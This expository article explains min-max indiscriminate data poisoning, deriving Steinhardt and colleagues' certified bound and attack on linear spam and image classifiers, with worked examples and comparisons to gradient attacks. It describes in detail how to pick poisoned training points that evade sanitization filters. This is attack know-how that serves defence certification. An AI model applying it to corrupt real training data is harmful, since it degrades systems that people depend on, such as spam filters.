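# Min-max indiscriminate data poisoning: using training loss as a stand-in for test loss

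## What indiscriminate poisoning is and why the best attack is hard to compute

Data poisoning attacks a machine learning system through its training data. Many systems learn from material that outsiders supply, such as emails, product reviews and insurance claims, so an attacker can slip in bad examples. In indiscriminate poisoning, also called availability poisoning, the attacker adds a small share of bad examples so that the trained model makes more mistakes across its whole task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Its target was a program that generated signatures of computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

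An attacker who can add only a few bad examples to a model's training data wants the ones that do the most damage. A defender wants to find them too, because a defence that withstands the worst examples will withstand all the others. Nobody has an efficient way to find them in general. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) approximates them by replacing the model's loss on new data with its loss on the training data.

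### How a spam filter learns

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses the Enron spam data, among other datasets. The Enron data has 4,137 training emails, each represented as a vector x of 5,116 word counts. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A linear classifier keeps one weight per word in a vector θ, adds up the weights of the words in an email to get a score θᵀx, and marks the email as spam if the score is positive.

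Training needs a measure of how badly a given θ does on a given email. Counting errors is the obvious one, but the count jumps from 0 to 1 and offers no slope to follow. A support vector machine (SVM) minimises the hinge loss instead:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y·θᵀx)

A spam email with score 2 has loss 0. With score 0.4, the filter still classifies it correctly, but by a margin of less than 1, so the loss is 0.6. With score −1, the filter lets it through and the loss is 2. The hinge loss is convex in θ, so every local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum.

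The average of this loss over the training emails is the training loss. The test loss is the average over fresh emails from the same source, and it is what users of the filter care about. When the filter has more weights than training emails, it can lower the training loss without lowering the test loss, for example by putting a large weight on a rare word that happened to occur in a single spam message. Regularisation discourages large weights by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An SVM trained this way on the clean Enron data misclassifies about 3% of test emails.

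### The game between attacker and defender

Steinhardt and colleagues model poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game starts with n clean training points drawn from the same distribution as the test data. The attacker sees these points and adds εn more, choosing the features and label of each. The defender receives the combined set without knowing which points the attacker added, filters it and trains a model on the remainder. The attacker tries to maximize the model's test loss, which the defender tries to minimize.

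The poisoned fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. On the Enron data, ε = 3% means 124 extra emails. Some papers, such as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), divide by the size of the whole training set instead, which makes little difference at a few per cent. The attacker may add points but may not alter existing ones. This fits the usual situation, since anyone can open an account and send mail, but editing stored emails would require breaking into the system.

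If the defender doesn't filter the training data, a single point can in some cases move the trained model arbitrarily far. For example, an email that repeats one word a million times has a very large effect on that word's weight. The defender therefore removes anomalies. This is called data sanitization. One simple filter computes the centre of each class (the average word-count vector of all spam, and of all legitimate mail) and discards any email too far from the centre of its labelled class. Another measures distance only along the line that joins the two centres.

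The feasible set F contains every point that passes the filter and is a valid input. For Enron, a valid input has word counts that are non-negative whole numbers. The million-word email lies outside F. An email of ordinary length that is labelled "spam" but consists of words common in office correspondence may well lie inside F, and training on it pushes the weights of those words towards spam. In the same way, the 2008 attackers wrote "spam" containing long runs of words from legitimate emails, and the spam filter began to block legitimate mail. If the defender estimates the class centres from training data that includes poisoned points, the attacker can also shift F. An oracle filter, which uses the true centres, prevents this but is only theoretical.

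The attacker in this game knows the clean training data, the filter and the training procedure, including λ. In the 2018 experiments of Koh and colleagues, the attacker also sees the test set. No real spammer has this much information. Steinhardt and colleagues justify the assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. Vassilev and colleagues likewise justify studying "white-box" attacks in general as a way to test a system against the worst case.

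An upper bound on the damage a fully informed attacker can do also applies to attackers who know less. But an attack that succeeds with full knowledge may work less well without it. An attacker who lacks the training data can collect similar data, compute poisoned points against a substitute model and hope that they also work on the real one. Xu and colleagues note that targeted attacks are much weaker when carried out this way.

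### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts poisoning by the kind of security failure it causes. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack, since people switch off a spam filter that blocks a quarter of their legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs or a chosen subgroup of inputs, for example to let one particular scam email through. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to misclassify any input that contains a trigger pattern, such as an odd phrase, so the attacker must control both some training data and later inputs.

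Availability poisoning usually shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, provided the defender measures accuracy on data the attacker has not touched. Targeted poisoning leaves those figures almost unchanged.

The categories overlap. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticize NIST's scheme for listing the same technique in several places, and they merge five of its entries into a single class called data poisoning. The mathematics partly supports them. In the formulation of Koh and colleagues, the attack is indiscriminate if the test data come from the usual data distribution, and much the same formulation describes a targeted attack if the test inputs are hand-picked. The name "Min-Max" also refers to an unrelated attack on federated learning, in which many clients train one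 model by sending updates to a server. That attack manipulates the updates rather than training points.

### The attacker's problem

Write C for the clean training set and P for the poisoned points. Koh and colleagues reduce the attacker's task to roughly this form:

maximise over P: L_test(θ̂(P))

subject to: P contains εn points, all of them in F

where: θ̂(P) = the θ that minimises (λ/2)‖θ‖² + the average of ℓ(θ; x, y) over C ∪ P

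This formulation already simplifies the problem by having the attacker maximise the hinge loss on test data rather than the number of errors, and by assuming that the filter discards no clean points. It is still a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another. The attacker chooses P in the outer problem, and the defender trains the model in the inner one.

The best attack is hard to compute because the poisoned emails affect the test loss only through the trained weights, θ̂(P). If the attacker adds one more "meeting" to one of the 124 emails, the test loss changes because the defender's training produces slightly different weights. There is no formula for those weights in terms of P, so the attacker has to train the model again to measure the edit's effect exactly. The attacker also has 124 × 5,116 word counts to set, about 634,000 in all.

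The inner problem is convex, so each training run is easy, but the test loss is not a convex function of the poisoned points. With the hinge loss, for example, a poisoned email that the trained filter classifies correctly by a wide enough margin has zero loss and no effect on the weights, so moving it slightly changes nothing. If the attacker moves it far enough, it starts to incur loss and shifts the weights in a direction that depends on where all the other points are. The attacker's objective therefore has flat regions and separate peaks.

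Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows moderately with its size. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites a 1991 result by Bard that this holds even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one is quadratic. These results apply to the whole class of problems and do not prove that any given spam filter is hard to poison optimally. Mei and Zhu solved one attack on linear regression in closed form, but no similar shortcut is known for an SVM with thousands of features and a filter in front of it.

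### Gradient attacks before 2017

Because the best attack was too hard to compute, researchers used gradient ascent to look for a good one. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced this method for SVMs. The attacker copies a training point from one class, flips its label, adds it to the training set and trains the SVM. The attacker then finds the direction in which a small movement of the point would most increase the loss on a held-out validation set, moves the point a short fixed step that way and updates the SVM. This second stage repeats until the loss stops rising.

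Working out the direction is the clever part. By the chain rule, the effect of a poisoned point x̃ on the test loss is the effect of the weights on the test loss times the effect of x̃ on the weights:

∂L_test/∂x̃ = (∂L_test/∂θ̂) · (∂θ̂/∂x̃)

The first factor is easy to compute. For the second, the attacker uses the fact that training stops where the slope of the regularised training loss is zero. If x̃ moves a little, the weights have to move so that the slope stays zero, and for a smooth loss this requirement determines their movement:

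∂θ̂/∂x̃ = −(1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ(θ̂; x̃, ỹ)/∂θ∂x̃

Here ỹ is the label of the poisoned point, N is the number of training points and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Biggio and colleagues derived a version for the SVM. Mei and Zhu generalised the approach to any learner with a sufficiently regular convex objective by replacing the inner problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy.

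In 2012, Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they showed, a single poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. But the training set was tiny and the defender had no filter. In 2018, Koh and colleagues ran an improved gradient attack on the 1-against-7 task with 13,007 training images and filters in place, and up to 3% poisoned data made no appreciable difference to the error.

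In Mei and Zhu's experiments, the attacker alters existing data so that the learner arrives at a model chosen in advance, which need not have high test loss. Using a dataset of 4,601 emails, the attacker tried to make a spam classifier ignore the word "credit". The attacker used gradient steps to find changes that achieved this with an effort score of 232 (a measure of the squared size of the changes), compared with 390 for simply deleting the word everywhere.

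The method is slow because each round requires training the model again, solving a linear system involving H, and, if there is a filter, projecting the moved points back into F. H has about 26 million entries for the Enron data and about 8 billion for the IMDB film reviews, which have 89,527 word features. Koh and colleagues avoided writing H out and moved only two distinct points instead of hundreds, but the attack was still too slow for them to include IMDB in their gradient experiments. The hinge loss also consists of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the formula gives poor directions unless the attacker first smooths the corner where they meet.

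The other drawback of gradient ascent is that it can stop at a local maximum of the test loss, even when a much better attack exists. In two dimensions, Biggio and colleagues could check for this by training an SVM for every position of the poisoned point, and gradient ascent reached a reasonably good maximum. That check is infeasible in 784 dimensions, but one comparison suggests how far gradient ascent can fall short. With ε = 30% on the 1-against-7 task, the gradient attack of Koh and colleagues raised test error by 7.5 percentage points when it updated its estimate of the filter during the attack, and by 1.1 when it did not. The attack that Steinhardt and colleagues had built for the same setting a year earlier, which did not use gradient ascent on the test loss, raised it by 39. Koh and colleagues allow that poor tuning or a bad starting point may explain part of the gap.

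Attempts to reduce the computation in each step of the attack began with *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). It replaced the complete training run with a limited number of training steps and traced the gradient backwards through them. This made the method usable on neural networks, though according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the networks in that first work had only a single layer. With this shortcut, the attacker still maximizes one objective while the defender minimizes another. Steinhardt and colleagues instead had both sides act on the same training loss.

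## Theory: how the attack is derived from the training loss

Steinhardt and colleagues have the attacker maximize the same training loss that the defender minimizes. The attacker's real goal is a high test loss, so the derivation has to connect the two losses.

### From test loss to a shared objective

Write L_clean(θ) for the clean training loss, which is the sum of the losses on the n clean training points, divided by n. Write L_all(θ) for the combined training loss, which is the sum over the clean and poisoned points together, again divided by n. The derivation has three steps:

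(i) L_test(θ) ≈ L_clean(θ)

(ii) L_clean(θ) ≤ L_all(θ)

(iii) The defender trains on all the clean points, plus the poisoned points that pass the filter.

Step (i) relies on the clean training emails and the test emails coming from the same source. With enough emails and a limit on the size of the weights, the average loss on the two sets should be close for any θ the defender might learn. The next section covers when this holds.

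Step (ii) assumes only that the loss is never negative, so adding 124 poisoned emails to the Enron sum cannot make it smaller. But the inequality can be very loose, because the difference between its two sides is exactly the loss on the poisoned emails. This difference is close to zero if the trained model fits those emails. Otherwise, L_all is high partly because of loss on the poisoned emails, which users of the spam filter won't notice.

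Step (iii) is an approximation because real filters also discard clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that remove 30% of the data, and Koh and colleagues remove 5% of each class. The step is reasonable if keeping the discarded clean points would have barely changed the model. Any error it introduces can only lower the estimate of the damage, because it assumes the defender finds the weights that best fit all the clean emails and the surviving poison. A defender who has lost some clean emails cannot fit that full set any better. Koh and colleagues add that the assumption ignores an attacker who places points so that the filter discards particularly useful clean emails.

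Put together, the steps bound the worst test loss, approximately, by

M = max over P ⊆ F of [ min over θ of L_all(θ) ]

M is the minimax loss, the highest combined training loss an attacker can force on a defender who trains optimally. The attacker picks P to maximise the same loss that the defender picks θ to minimise, so the bilevel problem has become a min-max problem.

With the shared objective, the attacker no longer needs the inverse Hessian H⁻¹. The gradient attacks used it to work out how the weights would move when a poisoned email changed. Here the trained weights already minimize the function the attacker wants to raise. The function is flat near its minimum, so a small movement of the weights has no first-order effect on it. The attacker can therefore hold θ fixed and compute only how the poisoned email's own loss changes, without solving a linear system.

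The 2017 and 2018 papers scale their losses differently. Steinhardt and colleagues divide the summed loss by n, the number of clean points, even when the sum runs over (1 + ε)n points. Koh and colleagues average over the whole combined set, so on their scale the clean training loss is at most (1 + ε) times the combined loss. With 3% poison, a combined loss of 0.09 on the 2017 scale is about 0.087 on the 2018 scale. The factor of 1 + ε is the same for every attack of a given size, so it doesn't change which attack is strongest. All losses below use the 2017 scale.

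The two papers also limit the weights differently. The 2017 paper caps the length of θ at a radius ρ, while the 2018 paper adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The penalty is never negative, so the upper bound still holds, but part of the bound's value may come from the penalty rather than from loss on the data.

### Reversing the order of play

M is still awkward to compute directly, because the attacker moves first and has to anticipate the defender's training. If the defender instead commits to a θ first and the attacker then chooses P, the value of the game is at least M, because moving second cannot hurt the attacker.

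The reversed game is much easier. Once θ is fixed, the losses of the poisoned points simply add up and no point affects any other. The attacker's best reply is to find the feasible point with the highest loss and submit εn copies of it. This gives

U(θ) = L_clean(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

and M ≤ U(θ) for every θ, including one picked at random. To get a tight bound, the defender looks for the θ that makes U smallest. U is convex in θ whenever the loss is, since the highest of several convex functions is itself convex. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that this remains true whatever F looks like, even if it is a scattered set of whole-number word counts.

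One simple choice of θ is the model trained on clean data alone. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, use it to prove a bound modelled on the min-max attack. For a linear classifier, they show that the error rate after the best possible attack is at most

clean loss of the clean-trained model + ε × (loss at a margin of −s)

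where s is the width of the feasible set measured along the clean-trained weights. The hinge loss at a margin of −s is 1 + s. The bound concerns the error rate as well as the loss because a misclassified point always has a hinge loss of at least 1. It also holds for the data distribution itself and not for a sample from it, so it doesn't need step (i).

The formula suggests that a defender benefits from a small clean loss and a filter that leaves poison points little room along the direction of the model's weights. Suya and colleagues caution that the clean-trained model need not give the tightest bound. If the feasible set is wide along that model's weights, a different θ with a slightly higher clean loss may give a lower U, so finding the tightest bound requires minimising U over θ.

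### The algorithm

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U step by step and keep the poisoned points that turn up along the way. Starting from θ = 0, each round goes as follows:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current θ.
2. Record this point as a poisoned point. Compute U(θ) and keep the lowest value seen so far, U*.
3. Move θ a step downhill on L_clean(θ) + ε × (loss on the point just found).

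After εn rounds, the attacker has εn poisoned points and an upper bound U* on what any other set of that size could have achieved. For Enron at ε = 3%, this takes 124 rounds. Each round needs one search for the worst point and one pass over the clean data, but no retraining.

For an SVM, the point with the highest hinge loss is the one with the lowest yθᵀx. If the label is "spam", the attacker wants an email full of the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail under the current model. The attacker can only choose points that pass the filter. With the two distance filters described earlier, the search is a standard quadratic program with a linear objective and a limit on distance. The attacker solves it once for each label and keeps the point with the higher loss. The same method works for logistic regression and any other model whose loss depends only on the margin yθᵀx.

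The search is harder because word counts must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues drop this requirement for the upper bound. Allowing fractional counts, such as 1.7 occurrences of "meeting", enlarges F, which can only raise the maximum, so U* remains valid. An actual attack, however, needs whole-number counts. For the Enron emails, they used an integer solver that finds approximately worst points. The IMDB film reviews were too large for that solver, so they solved the problem with fractional counts and rounded them up or down at random. The rounded points are no longer exactly the worst ones, so part of any gap between the attack and the bound comes from the rounding.

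The 2017 algorithm updates θ by dual averaging. The attacker keeps a running total of the downhill steps, sets θ in proportion to that total and reduces the step size whenever the norm of θ would otherwise exceed ρ. Koh and colleagues use ordinary gradient steps instead. They also add a burn-in period, during which the attacker trains θ on the worst points but doesn't record them. Without it, some of the poisoned points are chosen against a model that has barely been trained.

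The attacker does not have to decide in advance how many poisoned emails to label "spam" and how many "legitimate", because in each round the attack chooses whichever label gives the current model the higher loss. The gradient attack fixes the labels at the start. Koh and colleagues point out that choosing labels during the attack helps more with ten classes than with two, since the number of ways to divide the poison between classes grows very quickly as classes are added.

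### How far the attack can fall short of the bound

The algorithm produces an attack and an upper bound, but nothing so far rules out a high bound and a weak attack. Proposition 1 of Steinhardt and colleagues limits the gap between the two using regret, a quantity from the theory of online learning.

An online learner faces a sequence of loss functions f₁, f₂, …, f_T and has to choose θ_t before seeing f_t. Its regret is the total loss it incurred, minus the total loss of the best single θ chosen with hindsight:

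Regret(T) = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ)

Let T = εn be the number of rounds, θ_t the model at the start of round t and p_t the worst feasible point against it. Let V be the combined training loss after the defender trains on the clean data plus the recorded points p₁, …, p_T. Then

V ≤ M ≤ U*  and  U* − V ≤ Regret(T)/T

The proof is short. V is at most M because the recorded points are one of the sets the attacker could have chosen, and M is the maximum over all such sets. M is at most U* because M is at most U(θ) for every θ. For the remaining inequality, define the loss in round t as

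f_t(θ) = L_clean(θ) + ε · ℓ(θ; p_t)

Since p_t is the worst point against θ_t, f_t(θ_t) equals U(θ_t). Now average f_t over the T rounds for some fixed θ. Each poisoned point gets weight ε/T, which equals 1/n because T = εn. That is exactly the weight of a poisoned point in L_all, so the average is L_all(θ), and its minimum over θ is V. Dividing the regret by T therefore gives

Regret(T)/T = (average of the U(θ_t)) − V

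U* is the lowest of the U(θ_t), so it is no higher than their average, and U* − V is at most Regret(T)/T.

The proposition is useful because learners with low regret are easy to find when the loss is convex. Steinhardt and colleagues state that their own algorithm's average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T with a suitable step size, and roughly as fast as log(T)/T in many cases where the cap on the weights keeps binding. At 124 rounds, 1/√T is still about 0.09, and it is multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the weights and the slopes. The guarantee is therefore mainly useful for large datasets. On a small one, the attack may be closer to optimal than the proposition guarantees.

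Convexity also matters for the defender's training. M is defined on the assumption that the defender finds the θ with the lowest combined loss, which is a safe assumption for an SVM. Steinhardt and colleagues note that with a non-convex loss, an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, and the real loss could then exceed U*. The recorded points might still make a good attack, but U* would no longer be a valid upper bound.

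The proposition concerns only the combined training loss. It guarantees a nearly optimal attack on M, but how much that attack raises the test loss depends on the three steps that led to M.

### When the attacker can shift the filter

The argument so far treats F as fixed, as it is with an oracle filter. With a data-fitted filter, F depends on P because the poison can move the class centres. Putting all the poison at one point is then no longer the attacker's best reply to a fixed θ, because some points may be worth adding only to shift a class centre so that the filter accepts others.

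Steinhardt and colleagues handle this by letting the attacker choose a probability distribution over points instead of a list of εn points. Every point in the distribution must pass the filter that results from the distribution itself. The bound keeps its form, except that the worst average loss under such a distribution replaces the loss of the single worst point.

To attack a two-class SVM, the attacker never needs more than four distinct points, two in each class. In each class, one point has positive loss under the current model and changes the weights, while the other has zero loss and only moves the class centre. The proof merges points. If two poisoned points in the same class both have positive loss, the attacker can move both to their midpoint without changing the average loss or the class centre, because the hinge loss is linear in that region.

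Even with four points, the attacker has to choose both their positions and how much of the poison goes to each. For a given division of the poison, the problem depends only on the inner products between seven vectors: the four points, the two clean class centres and θ. Steinhardt and colleagues find the best positions by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem, over the 7 × 7 matrix of these inner products. They repeat this for many random divisions and keep the one with the highest loss.

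Proposition 1 fails in this setting because its proof averages the distributions found in different rounds, and the average of two distributions that each pass their own filter may not pass the filter it produces. Steinhardt and colleagues instead draw a candidate attack of εn points from each round's distribution and keep the best candidate. The upper bound still holds if the inner search finds the true worst case, but a search over random divisions might miss it. They acknowledge that the procedure lacks rigorous guarantees but report that it often works well in practice.

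### A one-dimensional example

A small example shows what the attacker gains and loses by targeting the combined training loss. Suppose each input is a single number x with label y, and every clean point satisfies yx = 1, so the positive examples are at x = 1 and the negative ones at x = −1. The filter passes any point with |x| ≤ 2, whatever its label. The model has one weight θ and is trained with the hinge loss and no regularisation.

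Every clean point has loss max(0, 1 − θ), which is zero once θ reaches 1. When θ is positive, the worst feasible point has yx = −2, for example x = 2 with the label −1, and its loss is 1 + 2θ. When θ is negative, the worst point has yx = +2. In both cases the highest loss is 1 + 2|θ|, so

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + ε(1 + 2|θ|)

With ε = 0.03, the clean term falls by 1 as θ rises from 0 to 1, and the poison term rises by only 0.06, so the minimum is at θ = 1, where U = 0.03 × 3 = 0.09. An attacker who puts all the poison at yx = −2 forces a combined loss of exactly 0.09, so M = 0.09 and the bound cannot be improved. But the clean loss at θ = 1 is zero, so the entire 0.09 comes from poisoned points that the defender has given up on fitting.

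No other attack of this size does better. The poisoned points can pull θ down with a combined slope of at most 2ε = 0.06, while the clean points pull it up with a slope of 1 until θ reaches 1. The attacker needs ε above 0.5 to overcome the clean points' pull. Even at ε = 0.49, where M has risen to 1.47, the trained model still classifies every clean point correctly with zero loss.

If the filter allows points up to |x| = u, the poison outweighs the clean data once ε exceeds 1/u. With u = 50, the attacker needs only slightly more than 2%.

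Now take ε = 0.6, with 100 clean points and 60 poisoned ones. The slope of U between θ = 0 and θ = 1 has changed sign, the minimum is at θ = 0, and U = 1.6. To see which attack the algorithm finds, follow θ with a small step size η:

- If θ is slightly above 0, the worst point is at yx = −2. The clean points push θ up with slope 1 and this point pushes it down with slope 1.2, so θ falls by 0.2η.
- If θ is slightly below 0, the worst point is at yx = +2. Both now push θ up, by 2.2η in total.

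So θ jumps up once, falls slightly in each of the next eleven rounds, and then jumps up again. Eleven of every twelve recorded points (about 92%) are at yx = −2 and the rest are at yx = +2, so 55 of the 60 poisoned points are at −2 and 5 are at +2.

With this mixture in the training set, the combined loss is 1.6 for every θ between −0.5 and 0.5. The attack has reached M, but the defender has no reason to prefer one θ in this range over another. Adding even a tiny penalty on large weights makes the defender choose θ = 0, where the clean loss is 1 and the model gives every input a score of zero.

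The attacker could do more harm by dropping the five points at yx = +2. With all 60 poison points at yx = −2, the defender's best choice is θ = −0.5, which fits the poison perfectly and gets every clean point wrong. The clean loss rises to 1.5, and the combined loss is also 1.5 because the poison contributes nothing. An attacker maximising combined loss would therefore prefer the mixture. Moving the poison inwards to yx = −1.7 does slightly more harm still.

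| ε | Position of poison (yx) | Trained θ | Combined loss | Clean loss | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | none |
| 0.49 | −2 | 1 | 1.47 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 55 points at −2, 5 at +2 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.00 | no decision |
| 0.6 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | all |
| 0.6 | −1.7 | −0.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 | all |

M is a valid upper bound in every row. It is nearly exact at ε = 0.6, where an attacker can push the clean loss as close to 1.6 as they like, and very loose at ε = 0.49. But an attack that reaches M by maximising the training loss can do less harm than one that doesn't.

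Koh and colleagues describe the same problem for small ε. If no model fits both the clean points and the poison, the defender does best by fitting the clean points and letting the poison have a high loss. A filter that removes high-loss points will then catch the poison. Their improved attack also requires poisoned points to have low loss under decoy parameters, so that the defender has a reason to fit them.

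The example also shows how the step size affects the bound. With ε = 0.03 and 100 clean points, the algorithm runs for only three rounds. If η = 0.1, θ has reached only 0.19 by the start of the third round, and U* is about 0.85. The attack is already optimal, since all three recorded points can be at yx = −2, but the bound is still loose. Because U(θ) is a valid bound for any θ, a defender who wants a tighter one can keep running the algorithm, and after eleven steps U falls to 0.092.

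### Which points do the most harm

The attacker doesn't need the mixture of −2 and +2. As long as every poisoned point has positive loss, only the average of yx affects the slope of the training loss. Sixty copies of a point at yx = −5/3 have the same average as the mixture and also force a combined loss of 1.6.

Koh and colleagues prove a general version of this for SVMs and logistic regression. Suppose the filter is fixed and the feasible points of each class form a convex set. Then if the attacker can make the defender learn some θ with a set of poisoned points, the attacker can also do so with no more poisoned points than before, placed at only two distinct locations, one per class. The theorem allows fractional copies of a point, so an attack that uses whole copies may only approximate θ.

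Suya and colleagues work out exactly where the poison points should go in one simple case, where the attacker's objective is the error rate itself. The inputs are single numbers, the two classes are equally common and follow bell curves of the same width, and the poison must lie between −u and u. The classifier is a threshold on the number line, with a weight of +1 or −1 that sets which side is positive. If u is large enough relative to the class centres, an optimal attack needs mislabelled points only at the two extremes, x = −u labelled positive and x = u labelled negative. The attack flips the sign of the weight if the budget and u are large enough, and otherwise moves the threshold.

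For the unpoisoned classifier, these are also the points with the highest loss for each label, so the min-max attacker considers the right candidates. But the attacker can still divide the poison between them in the wrong proportions. Suppose the classes lie symmetrically around zero and the budget is too small to flip the sign of the weight. To maximise the combined loss, the attacker has to split the poison evenly between −u and u, because any other split lets the defender lower the loss by moving the threshold. But with an even split, the two halves have opposite effects on the threshold, so it stays where it was. The attacker would raise the error rate most by putting all the poison at one end.

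### Maximising the clean training loss itself

An attacker could avoid the problem with unfitted poison by skipping step (ii) and maximising the clean training loss directly. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) does this for a defender who has no filter and uses logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The attacker adds a fixed number of points, half with each label, and chooses their feature values, which are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

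This brings back the bilevel problem. Like Mei and Zhu in 2015, Costa and colleagues replace the defender's training with the condition that the slope of the training loss is zero at the trained weights. They then rewrite that condition so that its only non-convex parts are products of two variables, such as a weight times a quantity that depends on a poisoned feature. A general-purpose solver can handle such products by splitting each variable's range into smaller and smaller pieces and bounding the objective on each piece. It returns the best attack found and an upper bound on all the others, much like V and U*. But here both values refer to the loss on clean data alone, so poisoned points that the model fails to fit cannot inflate them.

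Closing the gap between the best attack found and the upper bound is difficult. Costa and colleagues gave the solver an hour per problem. Their reformulation produced much tighter upper bounds than the direct formulation, but they still describe global optimality as difficult to certify. Their largest dataset had 58 features including the intercept, compared with 5,116 for Enron. Good attacks were easy to find without a guarantee of optimality, and a local solver with five random starts took less than a second on average for seven of their eight datasets.

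Even the clean training loss is an imperfect measure of harm. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails that Mei and Zhu also used, 5% poison lowered test accuracy by 26 percentage points. Raising the share to 20% increased the attacker's objective by 10%, from about 908 to 998, but the drop in accuracy was still about 27 points. Costa and colleagues explain that the predicted probabilities can get worse without changing how any email is classified, and that the training and test losses may respond differently to the poison.

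## Theory: when training loss does and does not track test loss

The min-max attacker raises the training loss to raise the test loss. Step (i) of the derivation treats the clean training loss and the test loss as nearly equal. This approximation is common in machine learning, but here the attacker has some control over which model the defender learns.

### Why the bound has to cover every model

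If someone fixes a spam filter's weights before looking at the Enron data, the filter's average loss over 4,137 randomly drawn emails will be close to its average loss over all email. But the defender uses those emails to choose the weights, which favours weights that happen to suit them. An attacker who has seen the same emails can pick poison that leads the defender to weights whose loss on the sample is especially far from their loss on all email.

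For example, suppose every email contains a message number that occurs in no other email, and the model treats each number as a word. Let ρ be the maximum allowed length of θ. The defender could use all of that length on the message numbers of the n training emails, giving each number a weight of size ρ/√n with the sign of its email's label. Every training email's score then moves towards its label by ρ/√n, and the training loss falls by up to that amount. The test loss doesn't fall, because new emails have new numbers. With ρ = 10 and 4,137 training emails, ρ/√n is about 0.16.

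An attacker could use this by adding poison that makes ordinary words misleading. During training, the model would learn to use message numbers to offset part of the damage on the clean training emails, but this would not help on new emails. Test loss would then rise more than clean training loss, so the min-max calculation would miss some of the harm.

Steinhardt and colleagues use uniform convergence to exclude what they call overfitting attacks, which make the test loss high while the training loss stays low. Uniform convergence means that a bound on the difference between the two losses holds for all allowed weight vectors at once, including whichever one the attacker brings about. If the bound is small, any attack that makes the test loss high must make the training loss high too.

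### How large the gap can be

They take their bound from Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2008), in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ of length at most ρ satisfies

|L_clean(θ) − L_test(θ)| ≤ ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))

Here n is the number of clean training points, R is the maximum length of an input vector x, and δ is the probability that the bound fails because of an unlucky draw of clean data. ρR is the highest score any allowed model can give any input. The bound applies to losses that depend only on the margin yθᵀx and change no faster than the margin does, such as the hinge loss. The poisoned points don't appear in the formula because they affect the test loss only through θ, and the bound covers every θ within the cap.

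The term √(4/n) comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the allowed models can fit labels chosen by coin flips. Models that can fit random labels can also fit chance patterns in a sample. Kakade and colleagues show that this complexity is at most ρR/√n for linear models with capped weights. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) gave tight bounds on it, so a sharper calculation is unlikely to help much. The term with δ accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 enlarges the total gap by only about 20%, but halving the gap takes four times as much data.

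At δ = 0.05 the gap is about 3.22ρR/√n. The table gives its value for the four datasets in the 2017 paper. The task in MNIST-1-7 is to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and in Dogfish it is to distinguish photographs of dogs and fish.

| Dataset | n | Gap | ρR at which the gap is 0.1 | ρR at which the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 0.028ρR | 3.5 | 35 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.076ρR | 1.3 | 13 |
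| Enron | 4,137 | 0.050ρR | 2.0 | 20 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 0.020ρR | 4.9 | 49 |

A model whose weights are all zero has a hinge loss of 1 on every point, so a gap of 1 gives the defender no useful guarantee.

For both image datasets, Steinhardt and colleagues computed an upper bound U* below 0.1 against an oracle filter, even with 30% poison. U* bounds the training loss, so the defender has to add the gap between training and test loss to bound the test loss. The gap is as large as the certified loss once ρR reaches 3.5 for MNIST-1-7 and 1.3 for Dogfish. The Dogfish value leaves little room, because a model needs ρR of at least 1 to give even one input a hinge loss of zero.

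ρR has to be larger when the classes are closer together relative to the length of the inputs. If a typical image lies R/10 from the boundary between the classes, the weights must have length 10/R to give it a margin of 1. Then ρR = 10, and the gap is 0.28 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.76 for Dogfish.

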